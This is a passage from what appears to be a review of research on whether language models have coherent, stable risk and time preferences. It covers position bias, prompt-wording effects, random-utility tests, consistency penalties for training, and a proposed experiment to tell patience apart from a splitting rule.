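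Buchanan and Foster provide the most detailed evidence on stability. In June 2026 they tested seven open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question described two investments by expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer A or B without reasoning first. For the open models, they read the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer. For the proprietary ones, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

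They summarized each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a larger $\beta$ means more risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 20, and another has 10 percent and 35. The second offers 5 points more return, but its term in parentheses is 1,325 instead of 425. A model prefers it if $\beta$ is below 5/900, or about 0.0056. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011, which implies that eight of the twelve models would prefer the riskier portfolio and four, including GPT-4o, the safer one.

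The researchers also ran six tests of whether choices fit a stable utility function:

| Test | What a score of 1 requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Favoring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.857–1.000 |
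| Valid answers | Giving only the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Irrelevant option | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122–0.920 |
| Identical options | Choosing each label equally often when both portfolios are the same | 0.000–0.836 |

The models did very well when the content of the options determined the answer, but much worse when only the presentation changed. On the irrelevant-option test, a score of 0.5 means that the odds of choosing one of the original two portfolios over the other changed threefold, and GPT-4o's score of 0.301 means that they changed more than fivefold.

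Low scores on the last two tests can exaggerate a model's inconsistency. When the two portfolios are identical, a model that answers decisively will score near 0 even if it leans only slightly toward one label. Conversely, Llama 3.1 8B scored best on both tests partly because its preferences were weak, which kept its odds close to even.

A better measure is how often position determines an actual choice. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This happened in none of the pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, 14 percent of pairs where one offered a higher return but more risk, and 42 percent of pairs that were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. Buchanan and Foster write in the main text that position bias has "no economic consequence" because it matters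 only between identical portfolios, but the 14 percent figure, from their appendix, contradicts this.

Reasoning aloud increased the position bias in the four small models the researchers tested, and reversed its direction in one of them. Reasoning also made choices more decisive, but the position bias grew more than decisiveness did.

### The same model with a different risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also repeated the test on the open models with two other prompts, a compact table and a neutrally worded version. The portfolios and the question stayed the same, but the estimates of $\beta$ often changed:

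| Model | Original prompt | Compact table | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

Llama 3.1 8B was clearly risk averse under the original prompt but almost indifferent to risk when the same numbers appeared in a table. In the earlier example, it would choose the safer portfolio under the original prompt and the riskier one under the table prompt. But it passed every dominance test under all three prompts and scored at least 0.97 on transitivity. A model's choices can therefore be highly coherent under each wording even when its preference changes between wordings. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B changed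 much less, so some models do keep a similar risk attitude when the prompt is modestly reworded.

Training can also give a model a preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until the gap between its scores for A and B matched the gap implied by a chosen $\beta$. They trained one version toward a $\beta$ of 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and another toward 0.0045. On new menus, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both differ from their targets by more than three standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster state that the targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals. The differences are still too small to affect most choices.

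Models with the right risk attitude did not necessarily make stable choices. An earlier training objective, which focused on the target utility, matched both values of $\beta$ about as well as the later one, but its two models scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on the irrelevant-option test. When the researchers added penalties for responding to position and to irrelevant options, the scores rose to 0.948 and 0.800.

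### Choices among 18 watches

A more recent test found instability in a current OpenAI model. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each choose an Apple Watch to buy for itself. They made 8,807 menus from 18 watches, including every pair and trio and a sample of larger sets. They asked each model about each menu 2,000 times and shuffled the watches every time so that none could benefit from always appearing first.

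A model can pass the test even if its choices vary, as long as their frequencies could come from a mixture of fixed rankings, as in a crowd of shoppers who each take the available watch they rank highest. A model with stable tastes and some random error in how it values each watch would also pass. No such mixture can make a watch more popular when another is added to the menu, so a model would fail if it chose watch A over watch B 40 percent of the time, then chose A 60 percent of the time after watch C was added.

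Both models failed, with p-values of 0.000. But with more than 17 million answers per model, even a trivial departure would be statistically significant, so the size of the failure matters more. Chang and colleagues measured the distance from each model's frequencies to the nearest set that would pass. It was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Spread evenly over the menus, this is equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points of choices from one watch to another in every menu for GPT-6 Luna, and about 5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

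Those are moderate departures, and there are no human choices from the same menus for comparison. The task also had no divisible budget, so the result doesn't predict how either model would score on GARP. It does show that newer models can still be inconsistent in this way.

### Whether a measured preference carries over

Even a coherent preference in one task may not predict much about choices in another. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) measured the risk attitudes of 54 models and 547 people in three ways. They used survey questions about willingness to take risks, choices between lotteries and guaranteed payments, and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to retrain for a new career. For the dilemmas, they scored how risky each model's advice was.

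The survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice would be, but the lottery choices did not. Incoherent choices are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had excluded models whose answers were too erratic to interpret. People showed the same pattern when they rated advice about their own dilemmas. Models may therefore have a fairly general attitude to risk that their choices over money do not reflect. Nobody has run the equivalent test for time preferences, such as checking whether a model's budget allocations predict its advice about saving or studying.

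Broader claims about models' values face a similar challenge. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied the same kind of forced choices and concluded that such findings may have overstated the models' coherence. Models that had time to reason were less incoherent, unlike the small models whose position bias grew in the portfolio study.

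### Consistency as a test and a training signal

Andrews treats consistency as useful whether or not it reveals a lasting preference. A developer can generate budgets automatically, collect a model's allocations and compute 1 minus the CCEI as a penalty. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with one another. The developer can report the penalty as a test result or use it in training.

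Andrews also suggests making the tests harder, with more goods, more budgets and a second model that searches for budgets likely to expose contradictions. These tests would catch careless answers more often but would not catch mechanical rules, since a proportional split satisfies GARP with any number of goods.

Varying the wording within a batch would be more revealing. Andrews would describe the same formal problem in several ways and score all the answers together. Suppose a model splits points in proportion to returns under the standard price wording and equalizes the two payments under the inverted one. It scores 1 under each wording when they are scored separately. In a standard round with returns of 0.5 dollars today and 0.16 next month, it chooses about 37.88 dollars today and 3.88 later. In an inverted round with returns of 1 and 0.1, it chooses 9.09 dollars on each date. Each pair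 of payments would have required only 75 to 77 points in the other round, so the combined score is at most 0.77, not far above random choice.

Andrews says coherence isn't enough, because a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals. Both fine-tuned versions of Llama did well on most of the tests but had very different attitudes to risk, which illustrates how little coherence restricts a model's goals. The penalty could also reward a meaningless habit, such as answering "50 and 50" to every budget question. Andrews therefore wants to use the penalty alongside other training signals.

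Aguiar and Kashaev have three objections to using the CCEI as a training target. A penalty based on the index could interfere with training in unexpected ways, developers would have to decide how much weight to give it, and the index depends heavily on how researchers design the measurement. The last objection is the most serious here, because a model could improve its score on one style of budget question without becoming more consistent elsewhere.

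Aguiar and Kashaev's alternative is to put consistency into the training data. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers whose choices satisfied GARP and used most of them to fine-tune Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon. They then had it predict the choices of the 154 people in the three-asset experiment, most of whom violated GARP. Prediction errors fell by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over longer horizons. They did not compare this with training on artificial consumers who violated GARP, so some of the gain may have come from practice with prices and budgets. Chronos-2 also predicts other people's choices rather than making its own. Aguiar and Kashaev describe the two approaches as complementary.

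### An experiment to separate patience from a splitting rule

One experiment on a fixed version of a model could test whether the model's allocations express a time preference. It would start with the 25 crossing budgets, to keep the consistency score, and vary the dates, the returns, the price wording and the answer format. The table compares a subject who discounts the future and prefers to spread payments over time with one who always splits points in proportion to the numbers in the question.

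| Change to the task | Time preference | Splitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both payments arrive today | Everything on the higher return | Same split as before |
| The later payment moves from one month to ten years away | More points on the sooner payment | Same split |
| Both payments move a month further away | Same split, or fewer points on the sooner payment if there was present bias | Same split |
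| Prices appear in the inverted wording | Same dollars on each date | Different dollars |
| The model chooses between two bundles from a budget line | Choice follows from the earlier allocations | No clear prediction |

The version with no delay is the most direct test. If both payments arrive today, the model has nothing to spread over time, so taking 64 dollars and 4 dollars instead of 80 loses 12 dollars. A model that still splits its points is following a rule or has misread the question.

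Long delays are needed to distinguish discounting from a rule of splitting the points evenly, because discounting has little effect over one month. Suppose a subject has square-root utility, discounts at 5 percent a year, and gets the same return per point on either date. The subject puts 50.2 of the 100 points on today when the later payment is a month away and about 73 when it is ten years away, while the splitting rule puts 50 on today in both cases.

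For models that put everything on the higher return, a second set of budgets should use realistic interest rates. With returns of 1 dollar today and 1.05 dollars in a year, such a model waits if its discount rate is below 5 percent and takes the money today if its rate is higher. For a one-month delay, the same annual rate gives a return of about 1.004 dollars, so the prompt must state returns to at least three decimals.

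The two-option questions would test whether the fitted utility function predicts choices it was not fitted to. A patient subject with square-root utility prefers 64 dollars today and 4 next month to 80 dollars today, because √64 + √4 is 10 and √80 is about 8.9. A model whose allocations fit that function should also choose the 64 and 4. If it takes the 80 dollars instead, its earlier splits did not come from a preference for spreading payments. The same subject would wait for 80 dollars next month rather than take 20 today, but a model that simply prefers the earlier date would take the 20.

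Researchers should ask one question per message, shuffle the order of the options and keep the model's role the same throughout. Four delays (none, a month, a year and ten years), two starting dates, two wordings and two sets of 25 budgets make 800 allocations. Repeating each one a hundred times would take 80,000 questions, less than 0.5% of the number each model answered about watches.

The pattern of failures would also help distinguish a time preference from a rule for dividing points. If a model responds sensibly to the dates but fails under the inverted wording, it probably has a time preference but handles prices poorly. If it passes under both wordings but its choices don't change with the dates, it has a reliable rule for dividing points and no measurable attitude to waiting.
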